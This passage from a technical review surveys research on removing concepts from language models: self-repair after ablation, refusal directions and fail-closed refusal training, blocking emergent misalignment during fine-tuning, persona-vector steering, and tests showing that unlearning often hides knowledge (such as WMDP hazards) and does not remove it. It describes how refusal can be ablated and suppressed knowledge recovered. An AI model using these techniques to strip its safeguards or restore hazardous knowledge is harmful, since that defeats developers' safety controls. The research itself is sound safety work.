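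These two mechanisms don't rule out real replacements. Rushing and Nanda suggest that several heads may be able to do the same job, and that the first to do it signals to later heads that the job is done. When they gave the backup heads in the name task the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backup heads began copying names too. This suggests that both kinds of head respond to the same signal. However, the idea can't explain everything, because the model didn't seem to compensate for the loss of some basic heads, such as those that look up the previous token.

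### Compensation as a standing counterweight

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that this kind of opposition explains self-repair in general. On their account, the network's weights already make the components that seem to compensate for an ablated component oppose it, and ablation removes what was offsetting their effect.

A single deletion compares the model only with and without the component, so it can't distinguish a counterweight from a backup that switches on. Ahmad and colleagues therefore weakened the component's signal in steps. They tested four language models from different families on judging whether a statement is true or false, pairing each true statement with a false one that differed in a single fact. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the model's preference for the correct verdict.

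They measured each intervention on these core neurons as a dose,

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ.

Here v is the value imposed on the neuron, m is the midpoint between its normal values for the true and false statements, and Δ is the neuron's normal value for the other statement minus that for the current one. A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 sets it to m, and −1 gives it the value for the other statement.

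On this scale, zero ablation is not neutral. Suppose a neuron's value is 6 for a true statement and 2 for its false partner, so m is 4. Setting the neuron to 0 is a dose of 2 × 4/(−4) = −2 for the true statement and +2 for the false one. The neuron no longer distinguishes the statements, but in both cases it pushes the model towards "false" more strongly than it does for an ordinary false statement. Mean ablation gives a dose near zero on average, but the dose still varies from pair to pair.

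At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much later components supported the correct verdict. They did this by giving a component the value it would have for the partner statement and recording how much the model's preference for the correct verdict fell. For doses between −1 and 1, this support was close to a straight line,

E(λ) = own + γλ,

where "own" is the component's support at a dose of 0, and γ is how strongly it depends on the core neurons. A counterweight has a negative γ, so it supports the correct verdict more as their signal weakens.

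For example, let own be 0.2 and γ be −0.7. In the unedited model the component contributes −0.5, so it opposes the correct verdict. Its contribution rises to −0.15 at a dose of 0.5 and to 0.2 at a dose of 0. A backup that switched on only after serious damage would stay near −0.5 at first and then rise sharply. Intermediate doses can therefore distinguish the two accounts, whereas someone who compared only the unedited model with a dose of 0 might call the component a backup.

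The measured responses were gradual. Ahmad and colleagues fitted lines to the contributions at doses of 1, 0 and −1, and these lines predicted the contributions at 0.5 and −0.5 with a median error of 9% of each component's range. Of the 81 later components they tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Fifty-two of these were counterweights, and the other 16 were relays, which lost strength along with the core neurons. On the name task in GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach also followed the law, and all seven were counterweights.

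They could also partly predict the strength of the link from the weights alone, by comparing the direction a core neuron writes to with the direction a later component reads from. The comparison's rank correlation with the size of γ ranged from 0.55 to 0.82 across models. This fits the claim that the link exists before any ablation. But the same comparison predicted a component's effect in the unedited model about as well, so it isn't specific evidence about compensation.

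These results are good evidence against a sudden switch in the tested components, but weaker evidence for the broader claim that self-repair has a single explanation. The main experiments used one type of question and components chosen because their outputs related to words like "true" and "false", and three of the ten heads in the name task did not follow the law. Ahmad and colleagues also acknowledge that another smooth curve might fit as well as a line.

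A component can have a negative slope without having opposed the right answer in the unedited model, where some of the components had little effect. If such a component helps more as the core signal weakens, it meets the definition of a counterweight, but it also behaves like a backup that engages gradually. The experiments show how compensation grows with the size of the intervention, but they don't rule out that some components take over part of the lost function.

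### Why a small change can be misleading

A toy model by McGrath and colleagues illustrates why the kind of compensation matters to someone trying to remove a concept. In the model, one component, x, copies an input u, a later component responds with f, and the output is y = x + f.

If f is always −x, the output is always zero. Deleting x changes nothing because the output never contained any information about u. If f is instead 0 while x is present and u once x is deleted, the output is u both before and after the deletion, because the information reaches it by another route. Measuring only the change in the output would give zero in both cases.

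In real models, a component that opposes the answer usually cancels only part of another component's contribution to it. If a model still answers correctly more often than chance after an ablation, some route must still carry the information it needs, even if another component has also stopped opposing the answer. In the name task, "Mary" is still in the sentence after the ablation, and any later head that can attend to it can copy it. Deleting a head that uses a concept therefore doesn't remove that concept from the rest of the network.

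A head may also help represent many concepts, and a concept may depend on many heads and neurons. Researchers can instead change a concept's representation in the residual stream, as concept scrubbing did for part of speech.

### Changing the concepts a model can report

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, deleted components that represent concepts a model can put into words. They found a direction in the activations for each token in the vocabulary. Averaged over many texts, this direction makes the model more likely to produce that token now or later. Only about 25 of these directions are meaningfully active at once, and together they account for less than a tenth of the variation in the activations. The researchers compare the directions to a shared workspace because many later computations can use the same representation.

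In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage and then answered questions about it. While it processed each question, the researchers swapped the components of its activations along the directions for "Spanish" and "French". The model then identified the passage as French and, when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked, and still detected a French sentence inserted into the Spanish text. Across eight passages, the swap changed the model's reports and inferences about the language almost every time, but left its continuations and its detection of inserted sentences largely unaffected.

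So the model had kept information about the language outside the directions that the researchers changed, and it used that information to write. Someone who tested the edit only by asking about the language could wrongly conclude that the model no longer represented the text as Spanish. Similarly, changing the represented line length changed the model's answer when someone asked for it, but didn't change where the model broke lines when continuing the text. The length didn't appear in the workspace unless a question required it.

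A concept can also return to the workspace within a single run. The researchers used questions with an unstated intermediate step, such as "How many legs does the animal that spins webs have?" They divided the representation of the intermediate concept ("spider") into a part inside the workspace and a larger part outside it. Swapping the workspace part for that of another concept changed the answer to fit the new concept in 61% of 90 trials, and swapping the outside part did so in 28%. Swapping the outside part while holding the workspace at its original values changed only 6% of the answers. Later layers had apparently computed the new concept from the outside part and written it into the workspace.

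Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten most active workspace directions at each token across a range of layers, except those for tokens the model was about to produce. The strongest version reduced accuracy on two-step questions to near zero, but the model could still classify sentiment, judge whether a sentence was grammatical and find answers in a passage about as well as before. Performance on mathematical problems fell less when the model wrote out its working, probably because it could then read the intermediate results from its own text. Because the intervention removed whatever concepts were active, it tests what the workspace does more than whether a particular concept can be deleted.

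Each direction corresponds to a single token, though many concepts need several, and swaps worked poorly for number words. If a behaviour persists after an edit, the model may be producing it outside the workspace, or the directions may have missed part of the concept.

### Replacing a concept and removing it

Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, extended the method to models that read images as well as text. They showed Qwen3-VL-8B pictures of national flags and asked for the capital of each flag's country. For each country, they selected a set of directions that reconstructed much of what distinguished the model's activations for that country from those for other countries. They then replaced the activations' components along these directions with components from another flag. When they showed a Canadian flag and substituted components for Australia, for example, the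 answer changed from Ottawa to Canberra. Even five directions per country were enough to redirect nearly every answer.

Removing the country had much less effect. Huang and Wang replaced the selected components with those from a run in which the model saw only a grey image, and most capital answers stayed correct, even with 35 directions. Putting the flag's components into the grey-image run recovered about 85% of the answers, so the selected components contained enough information to name the capital. But they were both necessary in the original run and sufficient in the grey-image run in only 15% of cases.

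These results are compatible, because replacing the country gives later layers the wrong country to work with, while removing it leaves them any other information about the flag that remains in the activations. Huang and Wang suggest that other components may also support the original answer. The directions they selected may have captured only part of the country's representation. The experiment doesn't establish whether later layers compensated for the removal or the removal was incomplete, but the model could still use the concept in either case.

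When the removal was repeated on nine models from three families, using 25 directions per country, the larger models in every family depended less on the selected country components than the smaller ones did. A deletion that removes an ability from a small model may therefore leave that ability largely intact in a larger one.

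## Blocking a concept while training continues

Self-repair leaves the parameters unchanged. If training continues after a deletion, gradient descent can also change the remaining components. If the arguments about human models are right, it will rebuild a concept that is useful and can still be inferred. Several experiments have tested this by pruning neurons or blocking directions and then training further.

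### Retraining a pruned model

In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) tried to delete the concept of a place name from three small language models (DistilBERT, DistilGPT2 and GPT-2). They fine-tuned each model to find names in text and label them as people, places, organisations or something else. They then ranked the neurons by how much their average activation differed between place names and other words, set the weights of the top half to zero, and retrained the model on the labelling task. For comparison, they also deleted a random half of DistilGPT2's neurons. The table gives the average F1 over three runs.

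| Stage | DistilBERT, place-name neurons | DistilGPT2, place-name neurons | DistilGPT2, random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before pruning | 0.937 | 0.434 | 0.443 |
| After pruning | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.219 |
| After 2 passes through the data | 0.915 | 0.454 | 0.330 |
| After 8 passes | 0.928 | 0.507 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT lost nearly all its ability to label names, then regained almost all of it within two passes. The results for DistilGPT2 are harder to interpret. Deleting random neurons did far more damage than deleting the ones that responded most distinctively to place names. We would expect the opposite if the ranking had found the neurons the task depends on. Lo and colleagues point out that the model recovered more slowly after random pruning, but it also had much further to recover.

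The researchers ranked the neurons again after retraining to find where the concept had gone. Before pruning, the last layer had the largest share of the highly ranked neurons, 22% in DistilBERT and 26% in DistilGPT2. After retraining, its share was 9% and 8%, and the largest shares were in layer 4 of DistilBERT and layer 5 of DistilGPT2. In GPT-2, the highly ranked neurons were spread fairly evenly over the layers. These figures show where the concept was strongest but don't measure how much of it had come back.

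The neurons that took over had often responded to related words before. One neuron in DistilBERT originally responded to "Bronze" and "Egyptian", among other words. After two passes, it responded to "Damascus" and "Maltese". After eight, it responded to "Maltese", "Malaysian", "Bronze" and "Egyptian". Lo and colleagues caution that the link between a neuron's old and new roles is only a tendency.

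The retraining data contained the labels for place names, so the models relearned the concept from those labels and didn't have to reconstruct it from proxies. The experiment shows that the effect of pruning doesn't last if the model is later trained on the concept, but it can't show whether pruning had removed the concept.

### Training a model to refuse in new ways

Chat models learn to refuse harmful requests, and in many of them refusal depends heavily on a single direction in the activations. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) repeatedly blocked the directions that carried refusal and trained the model to refuse without them, so that it would keep refusing even if one such direction failed.

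In round k, they search for a direction rₖ that controls refusal in the current model. Adding it to the activations must make the model refuse harmless requests, and removing it must stop the model from refusing harmful ones. They then block rₖ together with the directions from all earlier rounds, by replacing the activations h with

h − QₖQₖ′h.

The columns of Qₖ are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the directions r₁ to rₖ, and Qₖ′ is its transpose. The vectors have to be perpendicular because the directions may overlap. Suppose h is (3, 4, 5) and the blocked directions are (1, 0, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0). The components of h along these directions are 3 and 5. Subtracting both leaves (−3, 0, 5), which still has a component of −3 along the first direction. Using the perpendicular vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) instead leaves (0, 0, 5), which has no component along either blocked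 direction.

When the model processes a harmful request, the block applies at every layer and to every token. The model trains on 5,000 of these requests paired with refusals, most of which the original model wrote. To avoid learning to refuse everything, it also trains on 4,700 harmless requests without the block, with a loss that penalises departures from the original model's predictions. The text of each harmful request is still in the prompt, so the model can lower its loss by finding another way to recognise harm.

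After ten rounds, Coalson and Hong tested the ten directions they had found in Llama3-8B. Five of them, each added on its own, reduced the model's compliance with harmless requests to below 80%, and three of those reduced it to below 10%. When they removed all ten together, the model still complied with only 1% of harmful requests.

In a control experiment, each round blocked only the newest direction, so the model could keep using the earlier ones. This also produced five directions that brought compliance with harmless requests below 80%. But as the researchers removed more of the ten directions, compliance with harmful requests rose from 0% to 97%. The model had several directions that could trigger refusal, but no working substitute once they were all removed. To force the model to develop a substitute, training had to block every earlier direction.

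The directions may be "independent" only in a weak sense. Coalson and Hong accept a new direction of length 1 if the part of it outside the span of the earlier ones is longer than 0.00001, so two accepted directions could be almost parallel. The better evidence of independence is that the model still refuses with all ten directions removed. But the tenth round trains the model under that condition, so the test partly confirms that the training worked.

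A more independent check was to search the finished models for a new direction. In Llama3-8B, removing the new direction made the model comply with 17% of harmful requests, compared with 93% when the same procedure was applied to the original model. In Gemma2-2B, the figures were 1.5% and 93%. The finished models therefore depended much less on any one direction, though Llama3-8B still depended on one to some extent. The training also reduced average compliance with harmless requests from about 95% to 88.5%, across five models and two sets of requests.

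In Llama3-8B, the last five directions were also almost inactive on both harmful and harmless requests, while the first five were two to three times as active on harmful requests as on harmless ones. Coalson and Hong suggest that the later rounds led the model to encode refusal in another way, perhaps nonlinearly, that a search for directions can't detect. If they are right, a developer who repeatedly blocked a concept to remove it could end up with a model that still represented it in a form the developer's search would miss.

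Training pushed the model to rebuild the blocked concept about as strongly as possible here, because the loss penalized any failure to refuse a harmful request. When developers block an unwanted concept, the model may not need it to fit the training data at all.

### Blocking a direction that the data do not require

Concept ablation fine-tuning, a 2025 method by Helena Casademunt and co-authors, projects directions that represent unwanted concepts out of the activations during fine-tuning, which changes how the model generalises to new inputs. The model rebuilds little of a blocked concept because it can fit the training data without it. For example, suppose a model is learning to choose between two answers, and in every training example the correct answer is both the grammatical one and the one that mentions a woman. The model could learn to use either clue. If its developers block the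 direction for gender, grammar alone still gives the right answer every time, so rebuilding gender would not reduce the error.

In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) tested a related method on a harder problem. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as giving wrong financial advice, can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Ustaomeroglu and Qu wanted Llama-3.1-8B to learn to give bad financial advice without becoming misaligned elsewhere, so the behaviour they wanted to block was very similar to the one they wanted to teach.

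They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that describes a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a very large dictionary. They looked for features in layer 20 of 32 that changed during ordinary fine-tuning, and kept 20 that also controlled misalignment. Pushing the original model's activations along one of these features made the model misaligned, and pushing the misaligned model's activations the opposite way made it less misaligned.

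Instead of projecting these features out, they added a penalty to the loss. For a feature that rises with misalignment, the penalty is proportional to

max(0, z − z₀)²,

where z is the feature's activation in the model being trained and z₀ is its activation in a frozen copy of the original model on the same text. For a feature that falls with misalignment, z and z₀ change places. The model can thus use a feature as much as it did before, but pays a price for moving it further towards misalignment.

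One pass of ordinary fine-tuning on 5,900 examples of bad financial advice raised the share of misaligned answers on a separate set of questions from 0% to 40%. A moderate penalty reduced this to 21%. A very strong one reduced it to 2.8%, but 12% of answers were incoherent. Freezing the layers after layer 20 worked better, cutting misalignment from 38% to 3% with little extra incoherence. In each case, the model still learned to give bad financial advice.

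Penalising the same 20 features also worked for bad advice on other subjects and for code with security holes. On average across six subjects, one setting of the penalty removed 93% of the misalignment and reduced performance on the intended task by about 4%. Penalising random features, or features chosen only because they had changed, gave at best part of the benefit.

When training continued for more passes, however, misalignment gradually returned even under strong penalties. Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze the later layers to test whether they had learned to work around the restriction, but misalignment still returned. When they copied the original model's layer-20 activations into the misaligned model as it wrote its answers, the misalignment disappeared, so the signal was passing through layer 20 in some form that the penalty didn't cover. They searched that layer again and found other features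 that could control misalignment. Penalising these as well kept misalignment lower.

Misalignment probably returned because a general tendency to give harmful advice also helps the model predict bad financial advice, even though the model could learn to give that advice without becoming misaligned. Over long training, even a small advantage of this kind could favour the general tendency. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that stopping early could preserve the new skill and avoid misalignment in models trained on insecure code, but that in models trained on reckless medical advice, misalignment appeared early and could not be separated from learning the task. Whether a model can fit the data without a concept is therefore often a matter of degree, and the answer can change as training continues.

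### Supplying the direction during training

Runjin Chen and co-authors proposed almost the opposite approach in their 2025 work on persona vectors. A persona vector is a direction for a character trait, such as a tendency to flatter, computed as the difference between average activations with and without the trait. In preventative steering, developers *add* this vector to the activations while fine-tuning the model on data that would otherwise teach it the trait. The model then doesn't need to shift in that direction itself to fit the data, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains.

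A very small model shows how this differs from blocking. Suppose fitting the training data requires a total of 1 unit of some trait. The model can produce the trait by a known route, in the amount w, or by another route, in the amount u, and both start at 0. The loss is

½(w + u − 1)².

In ordinary training, w and u rise until they add up to 1. If developers block the known route, the loss becomes ½(u − 1)², so u rises to 1 and the model acquires the trait anyway. If they instead supply 1 unit of the trait from outside, the loss becomes ½(w + u)², which is already zero, so w and u don't change. When the developers stop supplying the trait after training, the model doesn't have it.

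Blocking a useful signal therefore leaves an error that training can reduce by rebuilding the signal elsewhere, while supplying the signal removes the error. Blocking can also work if fitting the data doesn't require the trait, because then it leaves no such error.

If the developers supplied only 0.6 units, training would make up the missing 0.4. If they supplied 1.5, training would push w + u to −0.5, and the model would lean away from the trait once they stopped supplying the units. In a real network, the vector may also capture only part of what the data teach, leaving the rest for the parameters to learn.

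*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) supports the premise that training adds such directions to a model. Its student models were trained on lists of numbers, as in the owl experiment, but the models that generated the lists had a trait's vector added to their activations. With fine-tuning that restricts how the parameters can change, the students' activations had shifted in a direction similar to the vector within 1,000 steps, with a similarity score above 0.5 for every trait. When all the parameters could change freely, the scores were lower but still above 0.3.

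There is less evidence that preventative steering is the better method in practice. Ustaomeroglu and Qu compared it with their penalty and found that the penalty prevented more misalignment for a given loss of performance on the intended task. However, they had designed the penalty, and their main comparison covered only short training, where the penalty works well. The penalty also did better than inoculation prompting, which supplies the trait by requesting the bad behaviour in the training prompts.

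Preventative steering also doesn't produce a model that lacks the concept. It works only if the later layers respond to the supplied vector, so the model must already be able to use what the vector represents. It keeps a stronger disposition to show the trait out of the parameters. This could help keep a model from becoming more flattering, but it wouldn't produce a model that has no representation of flattery.

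### Was the concept relearned, or never removed?

If a concept returns after further training, the training may have taught it again, or the removal may have been incomplete. Fine-tuning on the removed material can't distinguish between these explanations, and Feng and colleagues showed that even related material can add new information. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) introduces a test that avoids this problem for individual facts.

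Researchers start with facts that an unlearning method was meant to remove and that don't imply one another, such as the years of unrelated events. They fine-tune the treated model on some of these facts and test it on the others. This fine-tuning can't teach the model the test answers, because the year of one event doesn't reveal the year of another, but it can undo a general habit of withholding such answers. If the model then does well on the test, it must still have contained the facts.

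Their definition of complete removal uses mutual information. If Y is the answer to a question, θ the trained parameters and U the unlearning method, removal is complete when

I(U(θ);Y) = 0.

In other words, if the answer had been different, the treated parameters would be the same apart from chance variation. Deeb and Roger's example is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. They restrict the definition to answers that nobody could work out from general knowledge.

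They ran most of their experiments on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. They divided each set of questions into five groups of 157, fine-tuned on four groups and tested on the fifth. They tried three unlearning methods: RMU, training on wrong answers, and gradient difference, which raises the loss on facts to be forgotten while lowering it on text to be kept. For their main results, they used only versions that reduced accuracy on the retained material by 5% or less. They defined the recovery rate as the treated model's accuracy on the test facts after fine-tuning, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same fine-tuning.

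For facts learned in pretraining, including the years of historical events, general knowledge and the hazardous subjects covered by WMDP, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method. Guessing alone produces some recovery, so this figure isn't the share of information that survived. On four-option questions, a model that guesses has a recovery rate of 25% if the original model is always right, and 50% if the original is right half the time. But 88% is far too high for guessing to explain, unless the original model did little better than guess.

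Deeb and Roger used invented birthdays to check that fine-tuning on some facts didn't teach the others. They applied the same fine-tuning to a model that had not previously been trained on any of the birthdays. Its best accuracy on the test birthdays was 31.2%, not far above chance.

They also built a model in which they knew the facts were still present. They trained only the first half of its layers on the birthdays, until it was 98% accurate, and then applied unlearning only to the second half. This reduced accuracy on the birthdays to be forgotten to 35%, although the parameters that had learned them were unchanged. Fine-tuning on some of these birthdays raised accuracy on the others to 83%, so the test could detect hidden facts.

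The unlearning methods worked better on facts a model had learned in fine-tuning rather than pretraining. When Deeb and Roger taught a model the birthdays through ordinary fine-tuning, then applied unlearning, the recovery rate was still high for RMU but below 35% for gradient difference and training on wrong answers. They suspect that fine-tuning makes more superficial changes to a model, which are easier to reverse. They tested only one set of fine-tuned facts, but the difference is a reason to distrust evaluations that teach a model invented facts and then remove them.

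A low recovery rate doesn't prove removal either. If a separate mechanism hid each fact, fine-tuning on some facts might not reveal the others. Multiple-choice tests can also overstate recovery. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, a forum post, reports that only 40–47% of the answers recovered on WMDP seemed genuine when the author examined them. The rest came with contradictory reasoning or degenerate text.

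The test also doesn't work for general concepts or skills, because learning some examples of these helps a model with others. A model that has learned to label some place names will be better at labelling the rest, so Lo and colleagues couldn't have settled their question by holding some of the names back. For concepts like this, the natural comparison is with a model that never had the concept.

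*From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui et al., 2025) makes a similar comparison with image classifiers. Classifiers treated with a wide variety of unlearning methods recovered accuracy on the removed examples when trained further, while a classifier retrained from scratch without those examples stayed at 50%. The tasks are too different to compare this result directly with the 88% recovery rate, but it is further evidence that unlearning often leaves information behind. Siddiqui and colleagues could also predict how well a treated model would resist relearning by comparing its parameters with the original model's, including by measuring the distance between them.

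## Confining a concept to parameters that are later deleted

Developers who prune a trained network to remove a concept must first find the parameters that carry it, and they may miss some. They can avoid this search by deciding before training where the network will store the concept. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024) proposes doing this by controlling which parameters each training example may update. For example, text about virology might update only some reserved neurons, which the developers delete after training.

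In ordinary training, the gradient flows backwards from the loss through every component. Gradient routing multiplies it at chosen points by a number, called a mask, that depends on the example. A mask of 1 lets the gradient through, and a mask of 0 stops it there. If a component's output is a and the mask is m, the component passes on

m·a + (1 − m)·stop(a),

where stop(a) has the same value as a, but training treats it as a constant. The sum always equals a, so the mask changes what the network learns from an example without changing how it processes that example.

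Cloud and colleagues first tried this on an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a short code and rebuilds the input from it. Theirs compressed pictures of handwritten digits into 32 numbers. Pictures of the digits 0 to 4 could train the encoder only through the first 16 numbers, and pictures of 5 to 9 only through the last 16. A penalty on the size of the numbers discouraged the network from using both halves for the same picture. To test the split, they trained a new decoder on the last 16 numbers alone. It rebuilt the digits 5 to 9 well, but for 0 to 4 it produced nearly the same image every time.

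Routing and the penalty together produced a code that lacked one group of digits, which filtering the data would not have achieved. An autoencoder trained only on the other group still encodes the withheld digits well enough for a decoder to rebuild them with low error, presumably because all digits consist of similar strokes.

### Expand, route, ablate

For language models, Cloud and colleagues use a three-step procedure. They first add extra neurons to some layers (expand). They then train the model from scratch. On the text they want it to forget, they reduce or even reverse the updates to the original neurons in those layers, so most of the learning happens in the extra neurons (route). Finally, they delete the extra neurons (ablate) and briefly fine-tune the model on other text to repair the damage.

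One test of routing used a 28-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories. The forget data, meaning the text to be forgotten, was every story that mentioned trees, forests or woodlands, about 20% of the total. The remaining stories were the retain data. When all the tree stories were labeled, filtering them out of the training data produced the removal most resistant to fine-tuning on 64 tree stories. Routing did about as well as the unlearning method RMU, after correcting for the general damage that routing did to the model.

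When some of the tree stories had no label and the methods treated them as ordinary stories, the order changed, and routing raised the loss on tree stories more than filtering did, both before and after the fine-tuning. With half of the tree stories labelled, the increase was about 0.5 for routing and 0.3 for filtering, according to the forum post *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering*. But routing also made the model worse at the other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of text it was applied to.

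Cloud and colleagues then tried to remove virology from a model with 0.7 billion parameters. They labelled only 20 tokens, such as "virus", "RNA" and "vaccine", and routed them to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. After deleting the neurons, they fine-tuned the model on ordinary text for 32 steps and then on two biology documents for up to 20. Its loss on biology text was still 0.18 higher than before the deletion, compared with 0.03 for ordinary text. The increase was 0.17 when they excluded the 20 tokens from the calculation, so the neurons had stored more than those words. However, an increase of 0.18 is modest, and fine-tuning on two documents is a weak attempt to restore the knowledge.

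### Why unlabelled examples follow the labelled ones

When a filter misses a document, the model learns from it as usual. Routing seems to restrict learning even from unlabelled documents, an effect Cloud and colleagues call absorption. They suggest that the labelled examples create useful features in the removable part of the network. Those features then help predict similar unlabelled text, which leaves less error for the rest of the network to correct.

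A toy model shows how this could work. Suppose that text about the concept requires an output of y, and that the model's output is r + f, where r comes from the parameters that the developers will keep and f from those they will delete. The loss is

½(y − r − f)²,

and its derivative with respect to r is −(y − r − f). Let y be 1, and let r and f start at 0. Labelled examples update only f. Once f has reached 1, the derivative for r is zero, so unlabelled examples no longer teach r anything. The developers then delete f, and the output falls to 0.

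In practice, labelled and unlabelled examples arrive mixed together. If a share p has labels, every example updates f, but only a share 1 − p also updates r. Both stop changing when they add up to 1, which leaves

r = (1 − p)/(2 − p).

With half the examples labelled, the retained part, r, learns a third of the concept, and with 80% labelled it learns a sixth. Under filtering, the unlabelled examples train only r, so with enough of them it learns the whole concept (r = 1) at either labelling rate.

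Absorption therefore depends on the removable part being active when the model reads unlabelled text. In DEMix, an older design that Cloud and colleagues also tested, one group of neurons processes only the labelled stories and another processes everything else. With this split, the toy model's loss on an unlabelled story is ½(1 − r)², so training pushes r to 1. In the experiment, DEMix removed the tree stories only when every one of them had a label.

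Labeling one example can affect how a model represents related concepts. Cloud and colleagues trained a model while routing the token "California" to a single dimension of the residual stream. Afterwards, the tokens most closely aligned with that dimension included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", none of which they had routed.

*Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* describes the designated neurons as a path of least resistance. A model that can already use them gains little by storing the same facts elsewhere, provided there are enough neurons to hold those facts. This is the argument from usefulness in reverse, since training doesn't favor relearning a concept that is still available. A commenter objected that gradients flow through the designated neurons to earlier layers, which could also learn the unwanted material. The toy model has no earlier layers, so it can't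 be used to test this objection.

### Removing a language and a science

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking. They assign a few attention heads and MLP neurons in every layer to the forget data and divide the training text into three groups:

- On text that a classifier confidently labels as forget data, the whole model makes the prediction, but only the forget parameters learn from it.
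- On text that the classifier confidently labels as retain data, they set the forget parameters to zero, so the rest of the model learns to work without them.
- On all other text, training proceeds as usual.

The forget parameters are permanently set to zero after training. The masks apply to parameter gradients rather than activations, so labelled forget data can't update the retain parameters in any layer. This answers part of the commenter's objection, but unlabelled forget data can still update those parameters.

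Even perfect labels wouldn't completely block information about the concept from reaching the rest of the model, so the data-processing inequality can't guarantee that the rest learns nothing about it. The forget parameters are active on the unlabelled text, so the errors that train the rest of the model depend partly on what the forget parameters have already learned. In the toy model, the gradient for r contains f. Experiments are needed to measure how much information gets through.

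In one experiment, Shilov and colleagues removed Spanish from a 64-million-parameter model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. The forget parameters were one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 MLP neurons in each layer. Whenever the researchers deliberately left some of the Spanish unlabelled, the model's loss on Spanish was higher after gradient masking than after filtering, which means masking removed Spanish more thoroughly. Its loss on English was also somewhat higher. With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, the masked model's final English was about as good as a filtered model's 80% of the way through training. But at any given level of English, the masked model was worse at Spanish than the filtered model, so general weakness doesn't explain its higher Spanish loss.

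To measure leakage, they trained ordinary models on all the English and varying amounts of Spanish, and found how much Spanish these needed to match the masked model's loss. With 20% of the Spanish unlabelled, the masked model had read 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens but did only as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000. Leakage is the ratio of the second number to the first, about 0.7%. For a filter it is 100% by definition, because a filtered model learns normally from everything the filter misses. Across models from 8 million to 64 million parameters, leakage fell as size increased. In the largest, it was at most 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled.

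With a leakage of 0.7%, the model may have learned more than 0.7% as much Spanish, because the first million tokens of a language teach a model far more than the hundredth million. The 965,000 tokens could therefore supply a fair amount of basic Spanish. The downward trend is encouraging, because filters may have to become more accurate as models grow. Shilov and colleagues cite earlier work in which the number of malicious documents needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models grew. But the downward trend covers only an eightfold range of very small models.

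They also looked for direct evidence of absorption. In a model trained with perfect labels, they switched off the masks and measured how much Spanish and English text would each change the forget and retain parameters, relative to the parameters' size. Spanish text produced much larger updates than English text in the forget parameters, which is expected if absorption occurs. In the retain parameters, English text produced only slightly larger updates. This small difference is harder to reconcile with the low leakage, and Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of the updates may matter as well as their size.

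For a more realistic test, they trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology. Wikipedia's own classifier gave each article one label, so an article labelled as medicine or chemistry might still contain plenty of biology. They compared gradient masking with a weak filter, which removed only the biology articles, and a strict one, which also removed medicine, chemistry and the environment. At any given level of general performance, the masked model retained less biology knowledge than either filtered model. It also retained more knowledge of neighbouring subjects than the strictly filtered model. But it learned more slowly, and its general performance matched that of an ordinary model trained with 5–6% less computation.

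Shilov and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on equal amounts of biology and other text until their loss on biology matched that of an unfiltered model.

| Method | Fine-tuning steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| Gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

The training corpus contained about 137 million tokens of biology text (3.7% of 3.7 billion). Relearning biology after gradient masking took about two-thirds of that amount. This is good evidence that the deletion removed most of what the model had learned about biology, whereas RMU had mainly hidden it. However, some of the apparent resistance may come from the masked model's weaker general performance. When the researchers fine-tuned filtered models whose training they had stopped early to match the masked model's general performance,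 the masked model's progress in the later stages matched that of the weakly filtered model.

### Why relearning costs differ between studies

The filtered models here needed 85 to 92 million tokens to recover, while the document-filtered models of Glarou and Jaggi needed only 0.10 to 0.13 million. Both studies counted tokens until a model predicted the removed subject as well as an unfiltered model did, so the gap of several hundredfold can't be explained by different definitions of recovery.

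Unlearned models show a similar gap. RMU withstood 13 million tokens in the Wikipedia test but no more than 0.17 million in Glarou and Jaggi's test, even though they applied it to already filtered models. The gap therefore seems to come mostly from differences in the fine-tuning and the text, not from anything specific to filtering.

One likely cause is the number of tokens in each training step. Each step in the Wikipedia test used about 260,000 biology tokens, more than twice what Glarou and Jaggi's filtered models needed in total. If there is a limit to how much each step can change the parameters, larger steps use more text for the same progress.

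The choice of text probably matters too. Shilov and colleagues tested on the same kind of article that the unfiltered model had read in training, which made that model hard to match. The filtered model already knew how Wikipedia articles are written and mainly had to learn the biology. In Glarou and Jaggi's test, a filtered model could catch up partly by learning the standard phrasing of medical papers, especially if the unfiltered model had read few of them. Neither study isolated these causes. The amount of training needed to relearn a concept is best compared within a study, where the models undergo the same fine-tuning.

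### Modules that developers can switch off

A developer may want to withhold a model's knowledge of virology from the public but provide it to a vetted laboratory. Filtering requires training a separate model for each combination of subjects. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes GRAM, a method that produces all the combinations in one training run.

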